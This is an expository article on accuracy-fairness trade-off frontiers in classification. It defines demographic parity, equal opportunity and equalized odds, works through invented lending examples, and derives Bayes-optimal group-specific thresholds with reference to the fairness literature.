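# Accuracy-fairness trade-off curves in classification: defining, estimating and reading the optimal frontier

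## Classifiers, groups and the two numbers being compared

An accuracy-fairness trade-off curve shows the smallest gap in treatment between groups of people that any decision rule of a given kind can reach at each level of accuracy. Lenders, courts, hospitals and employers use such rules, often ones that computers have learned from past records. A rule that makes few mistakes overall can still turn down one group far more often than another. The curve shows people who build or audit a rule how much they could reduce that gap and how many more mistakes would result. It describes a whole population, which nobody can observe in full, so in practice people estimate it from a limited set of records.

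Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, measured discrimination as the difference in approval rates between groups and found that lowering it generally lowers accuracy. They also identified the classifiers that no other classifier beats on both accuracy and discrimination, which together form a trade-off curve. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, objected to that measure of discrimination and proposed two others based on errors. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, treated the problem as constrained optimisation, in which a classifier does as well as possible on the main goal subject to a fairness condition. Berk, Heidari and colleagues, in *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression*, summarised the trade-off as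 a single number, the "Price of Fairness", and compared it across six datasets.

### A lender with scores

Suppose a bank has to approve or decline loan applications. The *features* X are what the bank knows about an applicant, such as income, debts and payment history. The *label* Y, which the bank cannot know yet, is 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if not. (Many papers on lending code default as 1 instead, which swaps the meaning of the error rates below.) The *sensitive attribute* A is the applicant's group, here a or b. A *classifier* h is any rule that predicts Y from X, and h(X) = 1 means that the bank approves.

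A group-aware rule may use A when making predictions, but a group-blind rule may not. Excluding A often does little to reduce the difference between groups, because other features carry much of the same information. In *On the relation between accuracy and fairness in binary classification*, Žliobaitė (2015) trained a logistic regression to predict high income in the Adult dataset of US census records. With gender among the features, the share of men predicted to have high income was 18.3 percentage points higher than the share of women. Without gender, the difference was 17.6 points.

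The *score* η(x) is the probability that the label is 1 given the features, η(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x). In the invented example below, the bank has 2,000 applicants and only four scores occur.

| Score η | Group a: applicants | Group a: would repay | Group b: applicants | Group b: would repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 400 | 360 | 160 | 144 |
| 0.6 | 300 | 180 | 260 | 156 |
| 0.4 | 100 | 40 | 140 | 56 |
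| 0.1 | 200 | 20 | 440 | 44 |
| Total | 1,000 | 600 | 1,000 | 400 |

The *base rate* of a group is its share of positive labels: 0.6 in group a and 0.4 in group b.

The bank turns scores into decisions with a *threshold* t, approving an applicant whenever η > t. Approving an applicant with score η is correct with probability η, and declining is correct with probability 1 − η, so approving is more likely to be correct exactly when η is above 1/2. Setting t at 1/2 therefore gives the highest accuracy that any rule can have with these features. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan note in *Classification*, a chapter of their fairness textbook, that 1/2 is right only when both kinds of mistake cost the same. A bank that loses more on a default than it would have earned from a good customer needs a higher threshold. Hardt and colleagues considered a lender for whom a bad loan costs 82/18 times as much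 as a missed good one, and who therefore breaks even at a score of 0.82.

### Accuracy and three kinds of gap

*Accuracy* is the probability of a correct prediction, acc(h) = P(h(X) = Y). With its threshold at 1/2, the bank approves 700 applicants in group a, of whom 540 repay, and 420 in group b, of whom 300 repay. It also correctly declines 240 people in group a and 480 in group b. That makes 1,560 correct decisions out of 2,000, an accuracy of 0.78 overall and in each group.

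The second number is the *fairness violation*, which measures how far a classifier is from meeting a chosen fairness criterion. It runs from 0, when the classifier meets the criterion, to 1.

*Demographic parity* (DP) requires all groups to receive positive predictions at the same rate. Its violation is the difference in approval rates:

DP violation = |P(h(X) = 1 | A = a) − P(h(X) = 1 | A = b)| = |0.70 − 0.42| = 0.28

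*Equal opportunity* (EOP) looks only at people who would repay. It requires the same *true positive rate* in every group, meaning the same share of good applicants approved. The bank approves 540 of 600 in group a and 300 of 400 in group b:

EOP violation = |P(h(X) = 1 | A = a, Y = 1) − P(h(X) = 1 | A = b, Y = 1)| = |0.90 − 0.75| = 0.15

*Equalized odds* (EO) adds a second requirement, that the *false positive rate* should match as well. This is the share of people approved among those who would default, P(h(X) = 1 | A, Y = 0). It is 160 out of 400 in group a and 120 out of 600 in group b, or 0.40 against 0.20. EO therefore produces two gaps, and a common way to get one number is to take the larger:

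EO violation = max(0.15, 0.20) = 0.20

### Why closing a gap can cost accuracy

The bank's rule already makes the most accurate choice for every applicant, so changing a decision lowers accuracy, or leaves it unchanged if the applicant's score is exactly 1/2. For example, the bank declines the 140 people in group b with a score of 0.4, which is correct for 84 of them. Approving them instead would raise group b's approval rate to 0.56 and halve the DP violation, but it would be correct for only 56 of them, and accuracy would fall to 0.766. To remove the rest of the gap, the bank could also decline 140 of the 300 people in group a with a score of 0.6, chosen by lottery, which would lose another 28 correct decisions.

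| Rule | Accuracy | DP violation | EOP violation | EO violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 1/2 for everyone | 0.780 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Also approve group b at 0.4 | 0.766 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Also decline 140 of group a at 0.6 | 0.752 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

Both changes treat people with the same score differently depending on their group. Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved that the best rule under DP generally gives each group its own score threshold.

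Switching the decisions on borderline applicants reduces accuracy the least. Changing the decision on someone with a score of 0.6 or 0.4 loses 0.2 of a correct decision on average, compared with 0.8 for someone at 0.9 or 0.1. A bank with a much wider gap would run out of borderline cases and have to switch near-certain ones, losing four times as much accuracy per person. Kamiran and Calders expected that, for any rule based on scores, the first reductions in the gap would lose little accuracy and later ones would lose more.

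A bank that could foresee every repayment would have no borderline cases. It would approve 600 people in group a and 400 in group b. Its EOP and EO violations would be zero, but its DP violation would be 0.20, and closing that gap would require 200 decisions that the bank knew to be wrong, lowering accuracy by 10 percentage points. Kamiran and Calders proved that, for a perfect classifier, the accuracy lost equals the reduction in the gap times the smaller group's share of the population, here 0.20 × 0.5. Hardt and colleagues objected to DP partly because it rules out the perfect predictor when base rates differ, whereas EOP and EO always allow it.

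A real bank may be able to shrink the gap without losing accuracy. The argument above starts from the most accurate possible rule, but real banks do not know η, so their rules may have room to improve. If a bank's model is poor at telling good applicants from bad ones in group b, better data on that group may both raise accuracy and shrink the gap. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a study of property tax assessments, cites several cases where researchers achieved both by collecting more data or by accounting for bias in the data they had.

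### Populations, samples and model classes

So far the 2,000 applicants have stood for everyone the bank will ever see, and each formula above is a probability over such a *population*. A real bank has only a *sample*, perhaps a few thousand past customers. It can estimate accuracy by counting how often its classifier was right about them, but another sample would give a different estimate. With 2,000 independently drawn applicants whom the bank did not use in training, a general-purpose bound called Hoeffding's inequality puts the true accuracy within about 3 points of the measured one, at 95% confidence. That margin is about as large as the 2.8 points of accuracy lost in reaching demographic parity in the example, although a comparison of two rules on the same applicants is usually tighter. Gaps are harder to estimate precisely than accuracy because each rate is computed from only part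 of the sample. The true positive rate in group b, for example, depends on only 400 people.

In *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees*, Taufiq, Ton and Liu (2024) measured the same trained model on two test samples from COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants in Florida, and got two different trade-off curves. Between accuracies of 0.62 and 0.66, one curve looks clearly worse than the other. Someone who saw only the curves might wrongly conclude that they came from two training methods, one inferior to the other.

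The smallest possible gap also depends on the *model class*, the set of classifiers being considered. This might be all logistic regressions on a given list of features, or all neural networks of one architecture. If the bank uses only a single cut-off on income, its best available rule may be far from the best rule that uses all the features. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) distinguishes limits that come from the data from limits that come from the model class. When a class is too rigid to capture the patterns in one subgroup, unequal performance can persist even with unlimited, high-quality data. *Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) allows every possible decision rule, so its analysis depends only on the population, the decision-maker's goal and the fairness measure, and not on the technique used to build the rule.

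### What "fairness cost 2 points" leaves out

Suppose the bank makes the first change in the table and reports that improving fairness lowered its accuracy by 1.4 points. That change halves the DP gap and nearly eliminates the EOP gap. Giving up another 1.4 points closes the DP gap but reopens an EOP gap of 0.13, this time in favour of group b. The 1.4-point figure therefore means little unless the bank also says which measure it used and how large the gap was before and after the change.

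Hardt and colleagues analysed 301,536 credit scores from 2003 and found that the lender's profit, which they measured instead of accuracy, depended heavily on the choice of fairness measure. A single threshold for all races kept 99.3% of the maximum profit, while equal opportunity (EOP) kept 92.8%, equalized odds (EO) 80.2% and demographic parity (DP) 69.8%.

The trade-off also depends on the dataset. In *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026), giving up 2% of accuracy halved the approval-rate gap on the Adult dataset and reduced it by a third on a German credit dataset.

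Whether a fairness method helps can depend on the model and the starting gap. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) tested a standard tool that resets a model's thresholds after training, using several models in eight evaluations, in fields such as lending, criminal justice and education. Its effectiveness varied by field and model. It reduced the disparity in 9 of the 14 cases where the DP gap started above 0.2, and increased it in 3 of the 4 where the gap started below 0.05. In each of the other five wide-gap cases, the result reversed when Narla either set a minimum group size or fitted the thresholds on data kept out of training. Any accuracy lost with such a tool may not be due entirely to the fairness constraint. This one chose thresholds to maximise *balanced accuracy*, the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate (the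 share of would-be defaulters declined), rather than plain accuracy.

A gap can also shrink because the classifier approves fewer people overall. If the bank raises its threshold for everyone so that it approves only people with a score of 0.9, the approval rates fall to 0.40 and 0.16 and the DP violation drops from 0.28 to 0.24, but group b's approval rate falls from 60% of group a's to 40%. Žliobaitė warned that a classifier that approves almost nobody has a small gap by default, so a fair comparison has to take the overall approval rate into account. Her results for Adult include this rate. After she altered some training labels to offset the difference between men and women, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 83.5%, the DP gap fell from 17.6 points to 6.9, and the share of positive predictions rose from 20.1% to 22.1%.

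*Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2026) gives another fairly complete report, for COMPAS. Its constrained method lowered accuracy from 0.681 to 0.674, the EO gap from 0.242 to 0.154 and the DP gap from 0.171 to 0.122, and each figure is reported with its spread. A rival method lost 8 points of accuracy and still ended with wider gaps on both measures, plainly because it was a poor method. It is harder to say how much of the constrained method's 0.7-point loss was avoidable, because that depends on the smallest gap that any model in the class could have reached at each accuracy.

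## Defining the frontier for a class of models

Taufiq and colleagues define the smallest violation that a class of models can reach as a function of the required accuracy, written ψ. With H for the model class and Φ(h) for the fairness violation of a model h, the definition is

τ*(ψ) = the minimum of Φ(h) over all models h in H with acc(h) ≥ ψ

where Φ and acc both refer to the whole population. If no model in H reaches accuracy ψ, then τ*(ψ) is 1, the worst violation there is. The graph of τ* is the frontier.

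The curve for the bank with 2,000 applicants can be worked out by hand. Let H contain every rule that uses an applicant's score and group, including rules that decide some cases by lottery, and take DP as the criterion. Switching decisions on borderline applicants lowers accuracy by 0.1 points for each percentage point it takes off the gap, and there are enough borderline applicants to close the gap. So the curve is zero up to an accuracy of 0.752, rises in a straight line to 0.28 at 0.780, and jumps to 1 beyond that. The three rules that the bank compared, with accuracies of 0.780, 0.766 and 0.752, all lie on it.

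Other rules lie above the frontier. If the bank approves only people with a score of 0.9, its accuracy is 0.724 and its violation is 0.24, but τ*(0.724) = 0, so the bank could have had the same accuracy with no DP gap. A rule's excess violation is its *suboptimality gap*, Δ(h) = Φ(h) − τ*(acc(h)), which is never negative and is 0.24 here.

### Fixing the violation instead of the accuracy

Much of the literature turns the problem round. Hou and Zhang (2024), in *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification*, look for the rule with the fewest errors among those whose violation stays within a limit. Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, do the same for the DP gap. As a function of the limit δ, the best accuracy is

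acc*(δ) = the maximum of acc(h) over all models h in H with Φ(h) ≤ δ

For the bank, this is 0.752 + δ/10 for δ up to 0.28 and 0.780 for larger δ. The reverse form suits a lender whose regulator has set a limit on the gap, while τ* suits a lender that has a minimum accuracy to meet.

Sakata and Fukuchi also define the frontier without fixing either accuracy or fairness violation. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on both and strictly better on at least one. The frontier is the set of points that no model dominates.

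The three definitions agree wherever the curve is rising but differ where it is flat. The point (0.70, 0) lies on the bank's τ* curve, but a rule with an accuracy of 0.752 also has no gap, so it dominates that point. Similarly, acc*(0.5) is 0.780, but a rule with a gap of only 0.28 has the same accuracy, so it dominates one with a gap of 0.5. Ties cause a smaller problem of the same kind, because when several rules share the best accuracy within a limit, only those with the smallest violation are undominated.

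### Properties of every such curve

τ* never falls as ψ rises, because a stricter accuracy requirement removes models from the competition and adds none. The "at least" in the definition matters here. With "exactly ψ" in its place, the curve could go up and down.

If H contains constant rules, the curve τ* is zero at low accuracies. A bank that approves everyone, or no one, treats both groups alike, so its DP, EOP and EO violations are all zero. The better of these two rules has an accuracy equal to the share of the more common label, so τ* is zero at least up to that accuracy. This is only 0.5 for the bank, but it is much higher where one label is rare. Liang, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm Design*, analysed hospital records in which the label marks the few patients with the greatest health needs. A rule that flags nobody is wrong for 6% of Black patients and 2% of White patients,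 so it is at least 94% accurate with a DP violation of zero, yet it is useless for finding sick people. A curve can therefore be low simply because accuracy is a poor measure of how well a rule serves its purpose.

Enlarging the model class can lower the curve but never raise it, since the old models are still available. The lowest possible curve is the *Bayes-optimal frontier*, for which H contains every decision rule. Taufiq and colleagues object to using this frontier as a benchmark for real models, because a given class may be unable to reach it. On the Adult census data, none of the fairness methods they tried reached a published Bayes-optimal frontier. This is some evidence for their objection, but it is unclear whether the model class was too small or the training methods failed to find the best models in it.

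### Mixing two models

A bank can also toss a weighted coin for each applicant, following rule h₁ with probability w and rule h₂ otherwise. Hou and Zhang allow this by letting a classifier output a probability of approval instead of a decision, as do Menon and Williamson (2017) in *The cost of fairness in classification*. The mixture's accuracy is the weighted average of the two rules' accuracies. Each group's approval rate is averaged in the same way, and therefore so is the *signed gap* d, which is group a's approval rate minus group b's.

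The violation, however, is the absolute value of d, and

|w·d₁ + (1 − w)·d₂| ≤ w·|d₁| + (1 − w)·|d₂|

If both rules favour the same group, the two sides are equal, and the mixture moves along the straight line between the two points as w changes. If they favour different groups, the gaps partly cancel and the mixture lies below the line.

The bank's rule with an accuracy of 0.766 leaves group a's true positive rate 0.01 above group b's, and its rule with an accuracy of 0.752 puts group b's 0.13 above group a's. If the bank follows the first rule with probability 13/14 and the second with probability 1/14, the two gaps cancel exactly, and it meets EOP with an accuracy of 0.765. The straight line between the two rules would give a violation of about 0.019 for the same mixture.

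If the class contains all mixtures of its members, τ* is convex over the accuracies that the class can reach. Mixing the best models for two accuracy requirements gives a model that meets the averaged requirement with a violation no higher than the average of the two, and the best model for that requirement can only improve on this. Moving towards zero violation, each further point of reduction in the gap therefore requires giving up at least as much accuracy as the one before. Kamiran and Calders expected this pattern for rules based on scores, and here it is guaranteed. The argument also covers EO, because the larger of two absolute gaps obeys the same inequality. It does not cover a class of ordinary neural networks, each of which gives every applicant a fixed decision. A mixture of two such networks is usually not in the class, so their curve may have dents and steps.

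The absolute value also complicates methods that replace the limit on the gap with a penalty. The limit |d| ≤ δ combines two limits, one for each group that might be ahead. Menon and Williamson show that the weight on the signed gap is the difference between the multipliers of these two limits, so it can be positive or negative.

Lotteries are uncomfortable in practice because two people with identical files can get different answers. The bank needs them only because its applicants come in four large lumps. *Bayes-optimal* rules can do without them when scores are spread smoothly, so that no single score has a noticeable share of people. *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (2022) makes that assumption and considers only deterministic rules. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, go further and prove that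 a rule which leaves a noticeable share of decisions to chance never reaches the boundary of what is achievable, assuming that few people are close calls however one weighs the groups' errors against the gap. In such a population, a lottery loses accuracy because it ignores small differences in score that a fixed rule would use.

### Choices that move the curve

The frontier depends on the fairness measure. With the group-aware rules described above, the bank can meet EOP at an accuracy of 0.765, DP at 0.752 and EO at 0.750. One way to meet EO is to approve everyone in group b with a score of 0.4 and 40 of the 440 people in that group with a score of 0.1, most of whom will default. The frontier also depends on whether approval rates are compared by their difference or their ratio. Menon and Williamson discuss both, and trace the use of the ratio to the "80% rule" of the US Equal Employment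 Opportunity Commission. The bank's rule with an accuracy of 0.766 approves 56% of group b and 70% of group a, a ratio of exactly 0.8. It would satisfy an 80% limit on the ratio but has a DP violation of 0.14.

Whether the rule may use group membership can matter far more. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, note that people commonly read the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act as forbidding lenders to use different models for different groups. Every group-blind rule is also a group-aware rule that ignores the group, so the group-blind curve can never lie below the group-aware one. If the bank sees only the score, the smallest DP violations it can reach are as follows.

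| Required accuracy ψ | Group-aware | Group-blind, with lotteries | Group-blind, without lotteries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.53 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| 0.70 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

Closing the gap lowers accuracy by 2.8 points if the classifier can use group membership and by 24.8 points if it can't. The group-blind rule that closes the gap is absurd, because it approves people with scores of 0.6 and 0.4 and declines everyone with a score of 0.9. It declines them because a score of 0.9 is the best available sign that someone belongs to group a, where 40% of people have that score, compared with 16% in group b.

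A real bank sees many features, and some of them reveal more about group membership than a score does. Hou and Zhang attribute the gap between the group-aware and group-blind curves to errors in predicting the group from the other features. If those features identified the group perfectly, the two curves would coincide. *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (2026) treats the group-aware problem as a special case of the group-blind one, in which the inferred probability of belonging to a group is always 0 or 1.

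The table also shows how the suboptimality gap of the rule that approves only people with a score of 0.9 depends on the comparison class. The gap was 0.24 against group-aware rules, but it is 0.03 against group-blind rules with lotteries and zero against group-blind rules without them. Even when the suboptimality gap is zero, the bank could raise accuracy from 0.724 to 0.756 by approving everyone with a score of 0.4 or more, which leaves the DP gap at 0.24. The original rule is on a flat part of the curve, where a zero suboptimality gap does not rule out a more accurate model with the same violation.

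Finally, accuracy may be the wrong thing to trade against. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (2024) replaces the error rate with a *cost-sensitive risk*,

R_c(h) = c · P(h(X) = 1, Y = 0) + (1 − c) · P(h(X) = 0, Y = 1)

in which c sets the cost of approving a defaulter relative to that of turning away a good customer. At c = 1/2 the ranking of rules is the same as under accuracy. The mathematics barely changes, since this risk is also an average over people, but the decisions can change a great deal. Take a lender that breaks even at a score of 0.82, like the one that Hardt and colleagues considered. With the bank's applicants it would approve only people with a score of 0.9, leaving a DP gap of 0.24. Declining one of them costs it 0.08 units of risk, while approving someone with a score of 0.6 costs 0.22. So its cheapest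 route to demographic parity is to turn away 240 of the 400 best applicants in group a and approve nobody new in group b.

### Plotting the two groups' errors

Economists often draw a different frontier. Liang and colleagues put one group's error rate on each axis. In their terms, a rule is more accurate if it lowers both groups' errors, and fairer if it narrows the absolute difference between them. A rule's pair of errors is on the frontier if no other rule does at least as well on all three measures (the two errors and their difference) and better on at least one. *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2024) and Fallah and colleagues study how to estimate this frontier from a sample.

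In the original bank example, the most accurate rule is wrong for 22% of each group, and no rule has a lower error rate for either group. The group-error frontier is therefore a single point, even though this rule has a DP violation of 0.28. Constant rules have no DP violation, but their error rates can differ between groups. Declining everyone is wrong for 60% of group a and 40% of group b, a gap of 20 percentage points.

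The frontier's shape depends on the groups' errors under two rules, the one that is best for each group. The features are *group-balanced* if each group has the lower error under its own best rule, or if the two groups' errors are equal under both rules. They are *group-skewed* if one group has the lower error under its own best rule and an error no higher than the other group's under the other group's best rule. Balance arises, for example, when the features predict the outcome equally well in both groups but in different ways, so that a shared rule has to suit one group or the other. Every move along the frontier then lowers one group's error and raises the other's. Skew arises when the features mean the same thing in both groups but are noisier in one. The frontier then also has a stretch along which both groups' errors rise while the difference between them shrinks.

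A second invented bank has better records on group a, so its scores for that group are more decisive. The bank is not allowed to use group membership.

| Score | Group a: applicants | Group b: applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 400 | 100 |
| 0.6 | 100 | 400 |
| 0.4 | 100 | 400 |
| 0.1 | 400 | 100 |

A threshold of 1/2 gives both groups their lowest error, 16% in group a and 34% in group b. The bank can therefore narrow the difference only by making more mistakes on group a. It does this most efficiently at the extreme scores, where group a is concentrated. If it declines three quarters of the people with a score of 0.9, chosen at random, group a's error rises by 24 points and group b's by 6, so both end at 40%. Both groups are worse off, but the point is on the frontier because no shared rule equalises the errors at a lower level.

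Access to group membership would remove the harm to group b. Liang and colleagues prove that with group-specific rules the worse-off group keeps its lowest possible error all along the frontier. The second bank could then raise group a's error to 34% without changing group b's. That would still be levelling down. Liang and colleagues take no position on whether levelling down is desirable, though they cite an experiment in which 31% of subjects chose a more equal division of money that left someone with less and nobody with more. They do prove that if the features are group-balanced, no amount of weight on fairness in this sense can justify a proposal that raises both groups' errors.

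Both cases appear in their data. In the hospital records of 48,784 patients, the rule that is best for Black patients is wrong for 4.2% of Black patients and 1.9% of White patients. The rule that is best for White patients is wrong for 4.9% of Black patients and 1.8% of White patients. White patients have a lower error rate under both rules, so the features are skewed, and among linear rules the frontier is mostly the part where both groups' error rates rise. The second dataset has 101,766 records of diabetes patients, and the task is to predict readmission to hospital. The error rate is about 39% for both women and men, whichever group the rule is built for, so there is almost no trade-off.

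Liu and colleagues connect the two kinds of frontier. They describe each rule by three numbers: the two groups' error rates and a signed fairness gap, such as the difference in approval rates. With that choice of gap, the three numbers also determine a rule's place on an accuracy–DP plot, because weighting the two errors by group size gives the overall error. When fairness is measured separately from the errors, group balance no longer rules out losses for both groups. If the set of achievable outcomes has no kinks, the frontier avoids needless-looking losses of accuracy only when every rule that is efficient on the two errors alone already has a gap of zero. The original bank's outcomes do have kinks, but it shows the same effect, since its rule with no DP gap raises the error in both groups from 22% to 24.8%.

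## Finding the optimal curve when the distribution is known

The bank's applicants have only four possible scores, so the decisions worth changing are easy to list, and the curve follows from the list. When scores can take any value between 0 and 1, a formula replaces the list. It gives the most accurate rule for every size of gap, using only each group's share of the population and the distribution of scores within each group. The resulting curve is the Bayes-optimal frontier.

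Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved that separate thresholds are optimal when the gap must be zero, but did not work out what the thresholds are. In 2017, Menon and Williamson extended the result to rules that are only partly fair. Their thresholds contain a tuning parameter, which they did not tie to any particular gap. In *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban showed how to find the parameter for any limit on the gap.

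### From two averages to one threshold per group

In the formulas, the bank's group a is group 1 and its group b is group 0. From here on, a stands for either number, and π_a is that group's share of the population. Let f be the probability that a rule approves a given person, and let E[...] be the average over the population.

The first step is to write accuracy in terms of f. A decision on someone with score η is correct with probability fη + (1 − f)(1 − η), which equals (1 − η) + f(2η − 1). Averaging over everyone gives

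acc(f) = E[1 − η] + E[f · (2η − 1)]

The first term is the accuracy of declining everybody, which is the same for every rule. The second adds up what the approvals contribute.

The signed DP gap is group 1's approval rate minus group 0's. It has the same form:

d(f) = E[f · w], where w = (2a − 1)/π_a

The factor 2a − 1 equals +1 for group 1 and −1 for group 0. Dividing by π_a accounts for group size, since one more approval changes the approval rate of a small group more than that of a large one.

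Both quantities are *linear* in f, meaning that each person's decision contributes separately and in proportion to f. This makes the problem easy once the gap has a price. Call the price λ, and look for the rule that maximises

acc(f) − λ·d(f) = E[1 − η] + E[f · (2η − 1 − λw)]

Since no person's decision affects anyone else's term, the best rule approves everyone for whom the bracket is positive and declines everyone for whom it is negative. Solving for η gives the DP rule, which is to approve when

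η > 1/2 + (2a − 1)λ/(2π_a)

With a positive λ, the threshold is above 1/2 in group 1 and below 1/2 in group 0.

This rule also solves the original problem, which limits the gap instead of penalising it. Suppose the rule for some λ ≥ 0 has a signed gap of δ ≥ 0. Any other rule whose gap is at most δ has a penalty λd no larger than λδ. Its accuracy therefore cannot be higher, because the first rule maximises acc − λd.

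Finding the right λ is a one-dimensional search. Zeng and colleagues show that as λ increases from zero, neither the signed gap nor accuracy ever rises, so the best choice is the smallest λ that brings the gap within the limit. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound for the search, which is the larger group's share of the population. At that value, the group's threshold hits 0 or 1. The final λ is the slope of the curve, or roughly how much accuracy the bank would gain per unit of extra gap if a regulator relaxed the limit slightly.

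Zeng and colleagues derive the same rule from the Neyman–Pearson lemma of 1933, which shows how a statistical test can detect as many real effects as possible while keeping false alarms within a limit. The mathematics carries over because a fair classifier has to be as accurate as possible while keeping the gap within a limit.

### Thresholds for other criteria

For EOP only the weight changes. Let π_1a be the share of the whole population who belong to group a and would repay. The signed gap in true positive rates is E[f · w] with w = (2a − 1)η/π_1a, and the same steps lead to approval when

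η > 1 / (2 − (2a − 1)λ/π_1a)

as long as the denominator is positive. Menon and Williamson describe the difference between the two criteria as additive against multiplicative. DP charges or credits every approval in a group by the same amount. EOP does so in proportion to the score, because an applicant who will probably default hardly counts towards the true positive rate.

A lender that breaks even at a score of c instead of 1/2 shifts its thresholds from c. With more than two groups, the threshold for group a under exact DP is 1/2 + λ_a/(2π_a), where the λ_a sum to zero.

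EO is harder because it involves two gaps and therefore two multipliers. A single threshold per group often cannot match two error rates at once, so the best rule may need to randomise some decisions. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) gives randomised thresholds as the general form for exact EO, following Hardt and colleagues.

### People exactly on the threshold

The formula does not settle the decision for someone whose score equals the threshold, because the bracket is then zero. Zeng and colleagues therefore assume that the scores in each group have a probability density, so the share of people at any exact score is zero. They also assume that the weight w has a density. Under DP this second assumption always fails, because w is constant within a group, but it is not needed there. It is enough that the cumulative distribution of scores in each group has no jumps between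 0 and 1, as Sharma and colleagues assume.

This assumption fails for the bank with 2,000 applicants. Its groups are equal in size, so the thresholds are 1/2 + λ for group 1 and 1/2 − λ for group 0. When λ is just under 0.1, no decision changes and the gap stays at 0.28. When λ is just over 0.1, the bank declines all 300 people in group 1 with a score of 0.6 and approves all 140 in group 0 with a score of 0.4, which makes group 0's approval rate 0.16 higher than group 1's. At exactly 0.1, both sets of people are on their thresholds, and the bank can reach any gap between these two values by approving some of them by lottery.

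An earlier report by Zeng and colleagues, *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness*, handles such cases by approving people on the threshold with some probability. Denis, Elie and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness guarantee in multi-class classification*, use estimated scores and break ties by adding a small random number to each. Decisions are still partly random, but the effect is negligible for anyone not close to the threshold.

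### Dataset A

This example works through the whole calculation for an invented population, Dataset A, which has two groups of equal size. Scores are uniform on [0, 0.8] in group 0 and on [0.2, 1] in group 1, so the base rates are 0.4 and 0.6, as at the bank. Within its range, each group has a score density of 1/0.8 = 1.25, so an interval 0.1 wide contains 12.5% of the group.

With a threshold of 1/2 for everyone, the rule approves 0.5 × 1.25 = 62.5% of group 1 and 0.3 × 1.25 = 37.5% of group 0, a DP gap of 0.25. Its accuracy is the average of max(η, 1 − η). In group 0, people below 1/2 contribute 0.46875 and those above contribute 0.24375, for an accuracy of 0.7125. Group 1 has the same accuracy because its distribution of η is the mirror image of group 0's.

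Because each group makes up half the population, the DP formula gives thresholds of 1/2 + λ and 1/2 − λ. Write s for this shift. Raising group 1's threshold by s lowers its approval rate by 1.25s, and lowering group 0's threshold by s raises its rate by the same amount. The gap is then

δ = 0.25 − 2.5s

Switching the decision on someone whose score is a distance u from 1/2 loses 2u of a correct decision. Adding this up from u = 0 to u = s, at a density of 1.25, gives a loss of 1.25s² in each group and therefore also overall. Since s = 0.4(0.25 − δ), the best accuracy at a gap of δ is

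acc*(δ) = 0.7125 − 0.2(0.25 − δ)²

for δ up to 0.25, and 0.7125 beyond that.

| DP gap | Threshold, group 1 | Threshold, group 0 | Approved, group 1 | Approved, group 0 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.250 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0.7125 |
| 0.200 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 60.0% | 40.0% | 0.7120 |
| 0.125 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 56.3% | 43.8% | 0.7094 |
| 0.050 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 52.5% | 47.5% | 0.7045 |
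| 0.000 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.7000 |

Full parity lowers accuracy by 1.25 points. Halving the gap lowers it by only 0.31 points, a quarter as much, because the first people whose decisions change have scores very close to 1/2. In the bank example, every borderline case was equally far from 1/2, so halving the gap lowered accuracy by exactly half as much as closing it.

Turned round to give the smallest gap at a required accuracy ψ, the curve is

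τ*(ψ) = 0.25 − √(5(0.7125 − ψ))

between 0.70 and 0.7125, and zero below 0.70. It is very steep at the top. Giving up the first tenth of a point of accuracy brings the gap down from 0.25 to about 0.18, while the last tenth of a point before parity removes only 0.01.

A formula by Menon and Williamson provides a check: the loss in accuracy equals the share of people whose decisions change times their average |2η − 1|. At parity, those people are the 12.5% of group 1 with scores between 0.5 and 0.6 and the 12.5% of group 0 with scores between 0.4 and 0.5, which together make up 12.5% of the population. Their average |2η − 1| is 0.1, so the loss is 0.125 × 0.1 = 0.0125.

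EOP reduces accuracy by less in Dataset A. At a threshold of 1/2, the true positive rates are 0.78 in group 1 and 0.61 in group 0. The EOP formula equalises them at about 0.71, with thresholds of roughly 0.562 for group 1 and 0.429 for group 0, and accuracy falls to 0.707. Group 0's threshold moves further because fewer people in that group would repay, so approving one more of them raises the group's true positive rate by more.

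Group size has a similar effect under DP. If group 0 made up a fifth of the population, the formula would shift its threshold four times as far as group 1's, to 0.34 for group 0 and 0.54 for group 1. Reaching parity this way would lower accuracy by 0.8 points. Shifting both thresholds by 0.1, as before, would still lower it by 1.25 points.

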